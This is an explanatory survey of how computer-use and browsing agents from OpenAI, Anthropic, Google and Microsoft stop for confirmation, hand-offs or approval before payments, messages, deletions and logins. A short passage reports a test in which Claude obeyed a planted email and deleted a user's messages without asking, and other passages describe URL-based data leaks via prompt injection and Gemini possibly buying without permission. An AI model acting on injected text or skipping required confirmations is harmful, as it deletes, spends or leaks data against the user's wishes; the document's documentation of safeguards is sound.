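# How computer-use and browsing agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions

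## What are computer-use agents, and how can they stop for their user?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its interface by reading the screen or page, then clicking and typing. A browsing agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. People give these agents tasks such as filling in forms, booking a table, sorting email or shopping, and the agents carry them out through the same sites and programs a person would use.

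Agents that can shop or sort email can also buy the wrong thing or delete messages, so developers have made them stop at certain points. Some stops require a single click from the user, some require the user to watch the agent, and others don't involve the user.

### The working loop

Programs usually control one another through an application programming interface (API), a channel that a program's maker provides for other programs. A computer-use agent can work without one. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. The model takes in a screenshot, works out the next step using earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

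The model never touches the mouse itself. A developer's own program sits between the model and the computer, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for such developers, sets out the exchange:

1. The program sends the task to the model.
2. The model returns a list of actions, for instance a click at a given point on the screen and some text to type, and the program reads it.
3. The program runs those actions in order.
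4. It captures the new screen and sends the picture back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions.

Clicking in the right place takes some skill, so Anthropic trained its Claude models to count how many pixels the cursor has to move to reach a button.

OpenAI's list of possible actions consists of click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the cursor, and take a screenshot. The list doesn't distinguish trivial steps from serious ones. Clicking to enlarge a product photo and clicking to place an order are the same instruction with different coordinates, so something has to work out from the screen what a click will do before anyone can decide whether to stop it.

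OpenAI also supplies tools that let a model read a page's text and use its controls directly, rather than relying on screenshots. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it recommends a further method, in which the model writes short scripts that operate the interface. One script can combine several actions, with loops and conditions, so each step in the agent's own loop can include more actions. A script could in principle fill a basket and press the order button with no new screenshot in between, so a stop for the user would have to come before the script ran or from inside it.

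The loop can stop for the user at two points. The model can return a question instead of an action, or the surrounding program can hold back an action that the model has proposed. Google's version of the loop allows for the second. If the safety system blocks an action, or the user refuses it, the program can report that to the model or end the session.

### The products

Public use of the loop began in October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), called the capability "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. OpenAI released Operator three months later as a research preview, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Users directed its browser in plain language, without programming. OpenAI's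 *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a successor that combined Operator's browsing with a research tool and gave both a virtual computer.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial of an extension that works inside the user's own browser. The software developer Simon Willison noted the announcement in a post of the same title on 26 August 2025, two days after writing that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". OpenAI later built an entire browser, ChatGPT Atlas, around its agent. Built In's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Web Browser* (2025) covered the launch on 21 October. Google's Project Mariner and Perplexity's Comet browser are similar products from the same period.

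OpenAI's computer-use products have not lasted long. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says that this agent is also no longer available and directs readers to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks introduced in July 2026. ChatGPT Work has its own browser, which runs on a remote computer and is described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

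OpenAI first trained a separate model for operating computers, then moved developers to its general models. By 2026, computer use was a standard feature of the main model families, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* and Google's *Computer use* show for those two companies.

| Date | Developer | Product | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use (public beta) | Capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for developers |
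| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator (research preview) | Browsing agent for Pro subscribers in the United States |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Agent with a virtual computer, inside ChatGPT |
| 26 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome (pilot) | Browser extension for 1,000 subscribers |
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | Web browser with a built-in agent |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Work | Agent for long tasks across apps, files and websites |
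| 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and others | General models with computer use built in |

### Harmless and consequential steps

Ordering groceries is one of the everyday tasks OpenAI had in mind for Operator, and a wrong item is easy to replace until the agent places the order. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four from the supermarket where the user has an account. The agent opens the site, searches for rice, miso and salmon, compares packet sizes and fills the basket. If it picks the wrong miso, the user can swap it in a few seconds. The agent then signs in, enters a delivery address, picks a time and places the order. By then the user has paid for the wrong miso, and it is on its way.

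Paying is a consequential action, meaning a step that changes something outside the conversation and may be costly or hard to undo. Filling the basket meets only the first condition. It saves a new list on the supermarket's website, but anyone can empty a basket at no cost.

OpenAI drew a similar line. The *Operator System Card* (2025), its published account of the product's risks and safety tests, separates what a user wants (a "task") from the steps that lead there ("actions"). It grades both by how much they could harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad result. In its example of buying shoes, the only action that needs a safeguard is completing the purchase, after the agent has searched and gone through to the checkout. OpenAI's current wording for the cloud browser is broader, covering actions that are hard to reverse and also those that create "a financial,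 legal, account, or other real-world commitment".

The delivery address is a less obvious case. OpenAI's guide counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, and its list of sensitive data includes contact information. The user can still clear the field, but a web page's code can read what was typed before anyone presses "submit". On this view, the grocery order has a consequential step before the payment.

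### What each form of stop asks of the user

A *refusal* ends the task, or the part of it that the agent will not do. The user has nothing to approve and must either do that work personally or give it up. Operator, for example, refused to trade stocks no matter how clearly the user asked. Refusals are unsuitable for routine tasks such as buying groceries, but they suit tasks where even a watchful user's approval seems an inadequate safeguard.

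In a *hand-off*, also called user takeover, the agent pauses and the user performs the step, typically signing in to a site such as the supermarket's. ChatGPT agent would stop at the login page and ask the user to take control of its virtual browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user had control, so the model did not see the password. When the user returned control, the agent tried to resume where it had stopped, and sometimes had to ask again. The cloud browser has a narrower option for signing in. The user fills in a secure form, and the username and password go straight to the remote browser without passing through the model.

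The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products at MIT, records in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry that the user could take over and hand control back, and that the agent could also hand control to the user. Some hand-offs have little to do with danger, such as when the cloud browser asks the user to take over because it is stuck.

With *confirmation*, the agent does the work but states its next action and waits for the user to say yes or no. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator had drafted an email and asked whether to send it. In another, it had selected a batch of emails and asked before deleting them. For the groceries, a useful confirmation would list the items, total, address and delivery time when only the final click to place the order remained.

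OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask for confirmation immediately before the risky step, explaining the action and the risk. The agent may group several imminent actions into one request if each is well defined, but it should not include later steps that are still unclear.

A confirmation is easy to confuse with an ordinary question about what the user wants, but an agent asking for confirmation has to wait for the user's answer before it acts. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, go ahead when none came. That does little harm if the question is about brown or white rice, but it would defeat the purpose of a confirmation.

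OpenAI's *watch mode* required the user to be present while Operator worked on certain websites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email. Operator paused automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. The user then saw a notice that the site handled sensitive data, and could choose to keep the task paused or monitor it. The task could resume when the user came back.

Watch mode relies on the user to notice a mistake and step in, rather than asking them to approve particular actions. Inactivity and a change of page are only rough signs of inattention, so it may miss a user who is looking at the screen but thinking about something else. It also removes much of the convenience of delegating. The cloud browser, by contrast, can keep working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

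With *plan approval*, the agent starts by proposing the sites it will visit and the steps it will take, and the user approves them all at once. For the breakfast order, the plan might name the supermarket, the shopping list and the saved payment card. This interrupts the user only once, at a convenient moment, but the user has to decide without knowing the final price or which substitute the agent will choose if the salmon has sold out. OpenAI instead advises developers in its guide not to ask before the task begins if the agent can still make safe progress.

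A *site permission* gives the agent standing approval to act on a particular website. In the Claude for Chrome pilot, users could give or withdraw it in the settings at any time. By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new site. Users can instead have ChatGPT review the web address and ask only if the address seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend.

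An agent may need separate confirmation for an action on a site the user has already allowed. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a user who has allowed the supermarket's site should still get a confirmation before the agent pays. In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI has the agent ask immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

The other stops rely on a person, but an *action classifier* is a separate automatic check that reviews a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. A similar check runs at the cloud browser's login step, where a second model looks for signs of phishing before the user sees the sign-in form. Operator also had a monitor that inspected the screen, rather than the proposed action, and paused the task if it detected suspicious instructions. These checks require almost no attention from the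 user, but the user is never told about an action that the classifier has wrongly allowed.

### Permission given early, and permission forged

*Pre-approval* is permission in the original instruction that lets the agent take a named step without asking again. Under OpenAI's guide, a user who writes "log in to my supermarket account and fill the basket" has pre-approved the login, but the agent should still ask when it reaches payment. If the instruction doesn't give this permission or is unclear about it, the agent should confirm right before the step, according to the guide.

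Someone can try to forge that kind of permission through *prompt injection*, which means planting text in a page, email or file to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as one input, and may follow an instruction from the wrong source. In one of Anthropic's tests, before the company added new defences, Claude read an email that demanded the deletion of messages for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. To guard against such attacks, OpenAI's guide tells developers to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission, whatever the text on the screen claims.

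## Which actions do OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents stop for?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on which actions an agent should stop for, and the rules differ most on payments and messages. OpenAI wants an agent to ask before it pays for something, while Anthropic forbids its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, to pay at all. OpenAI is stricter about messages. It tells developers to have their agents ask before sending any, while Claude in Chrome can send an email without asking in the mode most users start with.

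The rules described here come from four documents, all dated November 2026: OpenAI's advice to developers (23 November) and its help page for ChatGPT's cloud browser (28 November), and Anthropic's permissions guide (12 November) and safety page (21 November) for Claude in Chrome. All four describe how the agents should behave.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI offers a confirmation policy with three levels to developers who build agents on its models. A confirmation policy is a set of written rules on which actions need a hand-off, a confirmation, pre-approval or none of these.

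OpenAI reserves the strictest level, the hand-off, for two kinds of action. The first is the final step of changing a password. The agent can open the account settings and find the form, but the user has to complete the change. The second is getting past a safety barrier in a browser or on a website. OpenAI's examples are a paywall and an HTTPS warning, which a browser displays when it can't verify that its connection to a site is secure. The paywall is an unexpected example because it protects the publisher's income rather than the user. OpenAI gives no reason for including either kind of action. Password changes are probably included because a typing error could lock the user out, and because the model doesn't need to see the new password if the user enters it.

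At the middle level, the agent performs the action but has to ask immediately beforehand. The original instruction doesn't count as the answer. If a user writes "email Dana that I accept the offer", the agent should still stop before it sends the email. OpenAI puts these actions at this level:

- deleting data, whether on the computer or in the cloud
- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access, such as an API key (a code that lets a program into an account)
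- sending, posting or submitting something, or otherwise representing the user to a third party
- confirming a financial transaction
- installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts or browser extensions, or running code in the browser's console, a panel meant for programmers
- taking medical-care actions
- changing the computer's own settings, such as its security settings or password
- solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated visitors
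- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them

The list calls for the same confirmation for changing a notification setting, which takes a moment to undo, as for making a bank payment, which is rarely so easy to reverse. Some entries are also vague. OpenAI doesn't define a medical-care action, though booking a doctor's appointment would need confirmation anyway because the agent represents the user to the clinic. "Submitting" could cover almost any web form, including a search box, but the words about representing the user suggest a narrower meaning, closer to submitting an application or a complaint in someone's name. OpenAI presents the list as examples, so developers have to decide which other actions need confirmation.

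At the most lenient level, the agent doesn't need to ask again if the user's first message explicitly pre-approves the action. This level covers logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading, moving or renaming files, passing an age check, accepting a browser's permission prompts, and clicking through another company's "are you sure?" warnings. It also covers entering code that the model has written into tools or the operating system, and passing on sensitive data if the user has approved that particular use of it.

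One request often includes actions that need different levels of confirmation. If a user writes "upload my CV and apply for the job", the agent can upload the CV without asking again, but it should ask before it submits the application. Likewise, permission to click through warnings doesn't cover "are you sure you want to delete this?", because deletion always needs a confirmation.

OpenAI's levels overlap in a few places. Changing the computer's own password is listed as an action to confirm, but the last step of changing any password requires a hand-off. Code that the model has written can run on pre-approval, but code in the browser's console needs a fresh confirmation, so a script that the model writes for the console falls under both rules. OpenAI doesn't say which level applies in such cases, though the stricter one would be the cautious choice.

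These levels did not change in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had published the same lists in June, in its main guide to computer use. It has since moved them to a page of technical recipes and left a short safety summary in the main guide. In that summary, OpenAI asks developers to leave the decision to the user when an agent is about to buy something, pass on data, or do anything destructive or hard to undo. The wording was the same on 2 October and 27 November.

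### Why typing counts as sending

OpenAI defines transmission as any step that shares a user's data with a third party. This includes messages, posts, uploads, shared documents and changes to who has access. Typing sensitive data also counts as sending it.

OpenAI doesn't explain the rule, but the likely reason is the same as for the grocery order's delivery address. A page's code can read a field before anyone submits it. Many ordinary sites do this to suggest addresses as people type or to save half-finished forms, and a malicious site can do it to collect whatever visitors enter. A user who says no after the agent has typed can't take back what the site has already received.

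A web address can carry data after a question mark, such as the user's email address or an order number. The site receives that data as soon as the browser requests the page, so OpenAI also counts visiting such an address as transmission. Otherwise, an attacker could use prompt injection, planting text that gets the agent to open a link containing the user's details, and the details would leak without the agent submitting a form or clicking a button.

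OpenAI generally tells developers not to have agents ask for confirmation early, but an agent must ask before it types sensitive data into a field. OpenAI's list of sensitive data covers contact, medical, legal and financial information, government identifiers, biometrics, passwords, one-time codes, browsing history and precise location. An agent buying shoes might therefore stop twice, once before it types the delivery address and once before it pays. It could combine the two requests if the steps were close together and well defined, but many shops calculate the delivery charge only after they have the address, so the agent might not know the total when it first asks.

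A user can avoid the earlier stop by giving narrow, specific permission in the first message, for instance "have them delivered to my home address, 12 Mill Lane". Otherwise, the agent should state which data it will share, who will receive it and why. It also has to use values the user has provided or authorised, and must not guess. An old address it finds in an email would not qualify.

OpenAI is less consistent about the most sensitive items. Its sample instructions let an agent type sensitive data without asking again if the user's first message gave specific permission. But under a later passage on prompt injection, the agent should stop and ask whenever a task involves sharing financial details, authorisation codes or medical information. If a user pastes in a card number and names the shop, the agent can enter the number under the first passage but should ask under the second.

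### What ChatGPT itself does

The three levels are advice to developers, who can adapt OpenAI's sample instructions. For its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI has only the shorter rule about commitments and actions that are hard to reverse. The cloud browser's help page gives confirming a booking and making a payment as examples, but it has no list of actions like the one for developers. A user therefore can't look up whether an action such as changing who can see a shared document will trigger a confirmation.

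Under the developer guide, an agent can treat the original instruction as permission to log in, whereas ChatGPT pauses at the sign-in page for the user to enter the username and password. The cloud browser then stays signed in until the session expires, so a second grocery order a few days later could start inside the supermarket account without another stop to sign in.

When OpenAI released the cloud browser in July 2026, it did not let the browser sign in to websites or complete payments, and tasks that needed either one stopped. OpenAI already promised that the browser would ask for confirmation before other commitments, and it told users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, any change in price or account details, and the action itself before approving. By late November, the browser could sign in to websites and make payments with the user's confirmation, although OpenAI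 warned that it might not support every transaction.

Early testers describe behaviour that fits these rules. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that ChatGPT asked by default before using a website, with separate confirmations for consequential actions. A tester for Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* saw it pause at a CAPTCHA and ask whether to complete it before doing so. This matches the developer guide, which lists solving a CAPTCHA as an action to confirm, though the tester noted that the test was not extensive.

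Some requests never reach the browser. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead, such as an email account that the user has linked, and apps have permission settings of their own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes three that a user may see:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
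- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions by itself, while riskier ones may need a confirmation or meet a refusal.

ChatGPT could therefore handle confirmation differently for two people who ask it to send the same email, depending on whether it uses a website or an app and which setting each person chose.

According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website in the app's browser, unless the user has already allowed the site or picked a more permissive setting, and it may also ask before saving a download. The app also has three modes for working with files and running commands on the user's computer. By default, ChatGPT works within one workspace and asks when it needs more access. In "Auto-review", ChatGPT reviews those requests automatically. With "Full access", it can edit any file on the computer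 and run commands without approval, so it may delete something without asking the user first.

OpenAI seems to have dropped watch mode when it discontinued ChatGPT agent. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* reported that, at the agent's launch in 2025, OpenAI required active supervision for tasks such as sending an email and had the agent refuse bank transfers. In June 2026 OpenAI still listed watch mode among the agent's safeguards for certain sites, and that description remains on the agent's help page. The cloud browser's help page doesn't mention watch mode, which would be a poor fit for a browser that keeps working after the user turns off their phone.

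Watch mode stopped the agent if the user left. The nearest thing to it now is advice that the user has to remember to follow. OpenAI tells users to stay present for account, security and payment steps when its coding agent, Codex, operates programs on their desktop.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Claude in Chrome is the released version of the Claude for Chrome pilot, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced it for every paid plan. It uses accounts the user is already signed in to, so it often doesn't need to log in. Users can give it tasks from a panel beside the web page, from Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work), or from Claude Code (its programming agent).

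Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which the user chooses from a menu. In "Manually approve", or Manual, Claude asks before it acts, but when it asks depends on which side panel the user has. In the older, "classic" panel, the user approves a plan and Claude then works alone within its limits. Claude asks again before it goes to a site outside the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. The newer panel, which runs on Cowork, has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it.

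In "Automatically approve", or Auto, an action classifier reviews what Claude is about to do, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. It looks for signs of prompt injection or stolen data and compares the action with the user's original request. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Auto is the default in the Cowork panel, but Anthropic still advises people to watch closely, or switch to Manual, for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

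With "Skip all approvals", or Skip, Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no classifier reviews its actions. Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust everything involved in the task, including each file and app. Hardly anyone could know that everything involved in a task on the open web is trustworthy.

Besides the modes, Anthropic has controls for particular websites and actions. On some websites Claude needs approval for every action, and the user can allow a single action, decline it, or give the site permission with "Always allow actions on this site". Even with that permission, Claude has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, such as letting another service into the user's account. Anthropic calls these "protected actions". According to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude also asks before it opens a financial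 site and can't open adult sites or known sources of pirated material.

### What needs permission in every mode, and what Claude may not do

Anthropic says four kinds of action need the user's explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information into websites, and permanently deleting something, such as by emptying the trash or deleting emails, files or messages.

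Other actions are off limits even with permission. Claude in Chrome may not:

- make purchases or other financial transactions
- trade shares or other investments
- give investment or financial advice
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or identity data
- download files from untrusted sources
- modify system files
- carry out instructions that come from emails or web content

Permanent deletion used to be on this second list. The 30 August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* still prohibited it in every mode. By 12 November, Anthropic had moved it to the actions that need permission and removed it from the examples of forbidden actions in its description of the classic panel. This is the clearest change to either company's rules that autumn. A user can now have Claude clear out an old mailbox, with the user's approval as the only safeguard against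 a mistaken deletion.

The ban on purchases replaced an earlier confirmation step. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks* reported that during the 2025 pilot, users could approve a purchase when Claude asked.

A few of the prohibitions are hard to apply as written. A literal ban on carrying out instructions from emails would stop Claude from helping a user who writes "do what my manager asks in her last email", which is a common kind of office task. Anthropic probably means to prevent prompt injection, where only the attacker wants the instruction followed. "Modify system files" is unexpected for a browser extension, since Anthropic directs people to Claude's desktop app for work with files on their computer.

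That desktop app can also operate other applications, under separate rules. Claude must ask permission before using each one, and Anthropic blocks some by default.

### Where Anthropic's rules conflict

Anthropic's guide seems to contradict itself about Skip mode. It says that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in this mode, but also that four kinds of action require explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode". This leaves unclear whether Claude would ask for confirmation if someone in Skip mode told it to empty the trash folder.

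There are at least three ways to reconcile these statements, and they would give users different amounts of protection. The four actions may be exceptions, in which case Claude does pause for them in Skip mode and Anthropic has described the mode too broadly. Or the original instruction may count as explicit permission, so a user who types "empty my trash" would get no further chance to stop the deletion. Or Skip mode may turn off the extension's approval buttons while the model, because of its training, still asks in the chat. Anthropic doesn't define "explicit permission" in the guide, so a user can't tell which of these to expect.

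If no automatic check runs in Skip mode, the ban on purchases presumably depends on the model itself refusing to buy things, which is a weaker barrier than software that blocks the click.

Anthropic's two pages are inconsistent about sensitive information. The permissions guide lets Claude enter it with the user's permission. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, but also gives entering sensitive information as an example of an action that needs confirmation. The ban could reasonably be read as covering only card and identity data, which the permissions guide also prohibits. Claude could then enter a phone number or home address with permission, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

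Claude has to ask before it downloads a file, even on a site that the user always allows, but downloading is not listed among the actions that need permission in every mode. It is therefore unclear whether Claude asks before a download in Skip mode, or in Auto mode when the classifier detects no danger. Claude may not download files from untrusted sources at all, but Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude decides which sources to trust.

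### Five requests under both sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to five ordinary requests. Each cell gives the most important stop, and "Unclear" means the documents don't contain a definite answer.

| Request | OpenAI's developer guide | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shoes | Confirm before typing the address, unless the user has approved that use of it; confirm before paying | User signs in personally; confirm before paying | Prohibited at the point of purchase |
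| Email a client | Confirm before sending | Unclear: sending is hard to reverse, but OpenAI doesn't name it; a connected app has its own settings | Manual: ask. Auto: the classifier decides. Skip: send without asking |
| Transfer money | Confirm before the transfer | Unclear: payments need a confirmation, but OpenAI doesn't mention bank transfers | Prohibited |
| Delete old emails | Confirm before deleting | Unclear: depends on whether the user can restore them | Explicit permission; unclear in Skip mode |
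| Change a password | Hand-off for the final step | Unclear: OpenAI doesn't mention password changes | Unclear: entering sensitive data needs permission on one page and is prohibited on another |

The two companies treat the risk of buying the shoes differently. A developer's agent that follows OpenAI's advice can take the order up to the final click, then ask the user to confirm. Claude in Chrome can compare prices and sizes, but the user has to complete the purchase. Anthropic's rules don't stop it from putting the shoes in the basket, so the user would probably take over at the checkout. That resembles a hand-off, but Anthropic classes completing the purchase as prohibited and doesn't describe a procedure for passing it to the user.

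Claude's mode matters most for requests to send email. Sending a message isn't on Anthropic's list of actions that need permission in every mode, or on its list of prohibited actions. In Auto mode, the classifier compares the action with the user's request, so an email to a client that the user asked for should go out without a stop unless something else about it looks unsafe. This check is good at catching an email that an attacker wanted, but it has less information for catching a wrong price in an email the user requested. A confirmation would give the user a chance to notice the error. Manual mode provides one unless the user has chosen to allow all actions on the webmail site.

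For the bank transfer, Claude in Chrome would ask the user for permission when it opens the bank's site, then refuse when it reaches the transfer. OpenAI's developer guide treats a transfer like any other financial transaction, so the agent needs only a confirmation, whatever the amount. It is less clear what ChatGPT would do. Its 2025 agent refused bank transfers, but the help page for its cloud browser doesn't state whether that still applies. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions.

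When an agent deletes old emails, the user can usually still recover them, because most email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks. OpenAI's developer guide requires confirmation for deleting any data, though the agent could ask once for the whole batch. The cloud browser's rule applies to actions that are hard to reverse, so it doesn't cover moving emails to the trash. Anthropic's rule covers permanent deletion, but it lists "deleting emails" as an example alongside emptying the trash, so Claude may need permission even when the emails are recoverable.

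Changing the password is the only one of the five requests for which OpenAI's developer guide requires the user to do part of the work. The closest guidance for ChatGPT is that users should never paste passwords into the conversation. OpenAI describes the cloud browser's secure form only for signing in, not for choosing a new password. Claude in Chrome similarly works with the password manager 1Password, which Anthropic says fills in the login without showing the password to Claude. This is also for signing in, so a careful user of either product would probably do best to change the password without the agent.

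## Which actions do other companies' agents stop for?

Agents from Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral AI also stop before some consequential actions, though these companies' published rules are mostly shorter than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents handle purchases differently. Google's agent in Chrome may hand the payment over to the user, while Perplexity's Comet browser asks for permission. One of Microsoft's research agents can pay without asking if the user authorised the purchase at the start.

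### Chrome's auto browse

Auto browse is the agent in Gemini in Chrome, the AI assistant built into Google's browser. The rules below come from the August 2026 version of Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which explains when the agent stops.

Before starting a task, Gemini shows the user its plan and waits for them to click "Start Task". Google tells users to check that Gemini has the request and their personal information right, but also warns that Gemini will choose the sites and may share that information with those sites. Someone who approves a plan to buy shoes could be letting Gemini give their address to a shop they have never heard of.

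Google says Gemini may then ask the user to take over for three kinds of step: finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service and creating an account. It "aims to ask" for confirmation before:

- starting a task
- sending communications
- modifying the user's data
- submitting web forms
- scheduling events
- opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data

Google recently added starting a task to its list, which did not include it in April 2026. For web forms, the list has the agent stop later than it would under OpenAI's developer guide, where an agent should ask before typing sensitive data.

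For a bank transfer, Gemini should ask before opening the bank's site and then hand the transfer itself over to the user. Claude in Chrome does something similar, but Google has a procedure for the handover, in which the user clicks "Take over task", completes the step and clicks "Give back task". For an email, Gemini only needs to ask for confirmation. "Modifying the user's data" is broad enough to cover deleting old messages or changing an account setting, but Google doesn't list either one or mention password changes.

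Auto browse can use any site the user is already signed in to, so many tasks involve no sign-in. On other sites, Gemini can ask permission to have Google Password Manager fill in the login, and Gemini doesn't see the password. Chrome keeps a list of the sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and the user can remove sites from it.

Google doesn't promise that any of these stops will happen. According to 9to5Google, Google says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, then either get permission or ask the user to do the next step. Google's launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, also leaves both options open for purchases and social media posts. The help page more specifically describes Gemini handing the end of a purchase over to the user, but it warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission and that the user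 would be responsible.

A user can turn auto browse off completely, but Google gives no setting that keeps the agent and removes its pauses.

The rules differ slightly for requests made through Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser. Spark asks for permission to connect to Chrome on each device, then for confirmation of every task that involves browsing. It can sign in through the password manager in the user's Chrome, but in the remote browser it stops at the sign-in page until the user takes over. If the user shuts the laptop halfway through a task, Spark may move to the remote browser, and the user could then have to take over a login that Spark would otherwise have needed only permission to complete.

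When a user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops browsing, but Gemini tries to find a way to continue the task and may use the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's text box.

### Google's rules for developers

Google is firmer with companies that build agents on its models. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), dated 7 October, it requires human confirmation for four kinds of action:

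- completing financial or retail payments
- accessing sensitive information, such as health or financial records
- sending communications
- modifying or managing files

OpenAI only recommends stopping before payment, whereas Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a confirmation that Google requires. A developer who removed the stop before payment would therefore be breaking an agreement with Google.

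The confirmation can come from "a developer or user", so the person who approves a payment may not be the one paying. A company that runs an agent for its customers could presumably have its own staff approve the orders.

The list includes managing files but not signing in or changing account settings. Google also suggests organising files as a use for the model, and an agent that asked about each photo in a folder of 300 would be slower than doing the job by hand. Google doesn't explain whether one confirmation can cover a batch, as it can under OpenAI's guide.

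### Copilot in Edge

According to the August 2026 version of Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the Copilot agent in the Edge browser asks for the user's "attention and supervision" when it buys an item, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. On higher-risk sites, such as banking or email, it asks the user to monitor the work or take control.

Microsoft lists confirmation, supervision and taking control together without saying which actions require which, so it is unclear what happens when Copilot reaches the "Buy" button. "Attention and supervision" could mean that the user has to confirm the purchase, or only that the user has to be present, as in OpenAI's old watch mode.

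Copilot can't use saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet. If it needs payment details, it asks the user, who can take control of the tab and type them in. Microsoft's first example of when Copilot will ask for the user's attention is buying something. However, Microsoft also advises new users to avoid banking, share trading and credit card details, which rules out most purchases.

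Microsoft doesn't list signing in as a reason to stop. As in Chrome, Copilot has access to sites where the user is already signed in. A bank transfer falls under the rule for banking sites, so the user should at least have to watch. Microsoft doesn't mention changes to passwords or account settings.

The settings that users can change are about websites:

- "Light" lets Copilot act on most sites without asking.
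- "Balanced", which Microsoft recommends, lets it use popular, commonly trusted sites and has it ask about less familiar ones.
- "Strict" has it ask about every site.

When Copilot asks about a site, the user can allow a single action, always allow the site, or cancel. Microsoft doesn't say that "Light" or "Always allow" also removes the stop before a purchase. It describes that stop separately, so the safer reading is that the stop remains, but a user would have to test this.

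The earlier preview of this agent had a few rules that users could not relax. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (23 October 2025) says the company had disabled downloads and stopped the agent from opening other programs, reaching the browser's settings or giving a website access to the camera.

The preview also asked for confirmation when a site seemed unrelated to the task. In Microsoft's sample prompt, the site is Wikipedia, which suggests that a cautious check might often interrupt ordinary research.

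### Microsoft's agents outside the browser

Microsoft is vaguest about Copilot Actions in Windows, an experimental agent that works with the files and programs on a user's PC. Microsoft wrote in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) that the agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions. It didn't name any such actions, so a user can't look up whether sending an email counts.

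Microsoft's stated goal for Windows agents in general is much stricter. According to *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated on 5 December, users should approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. An agent that only "may" ask about sensitive steps would fall well short of that goal, unless Microsoft counts the user's first instruction as approval of everything that follows.

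The agent feature in Windows is off until an administrator enables it. By default, an agent must then ask before it uses six common folders, including Documents and Pictures, but the user can choose to always or never allow access instead. Windows grants read and write permission together, so a user who lets an agent read a contract also lets it overwrite the contract.

Microsoft's Copilot Tasks agent works in the background with its own computer and browser. In *Copilot Tasks*, Microsoft says it designed the agent to ask for consent before "meaningful actions" such as spending money or sending a message. Microsoft also suggests using it to watch hotel prices and rebook automatically when they fall. If Copilot asks before each rebooking, the cheaper room may be taken before the user responds. But Copilot could spend money weeks later without asking again if the original instruction counts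 as consent.

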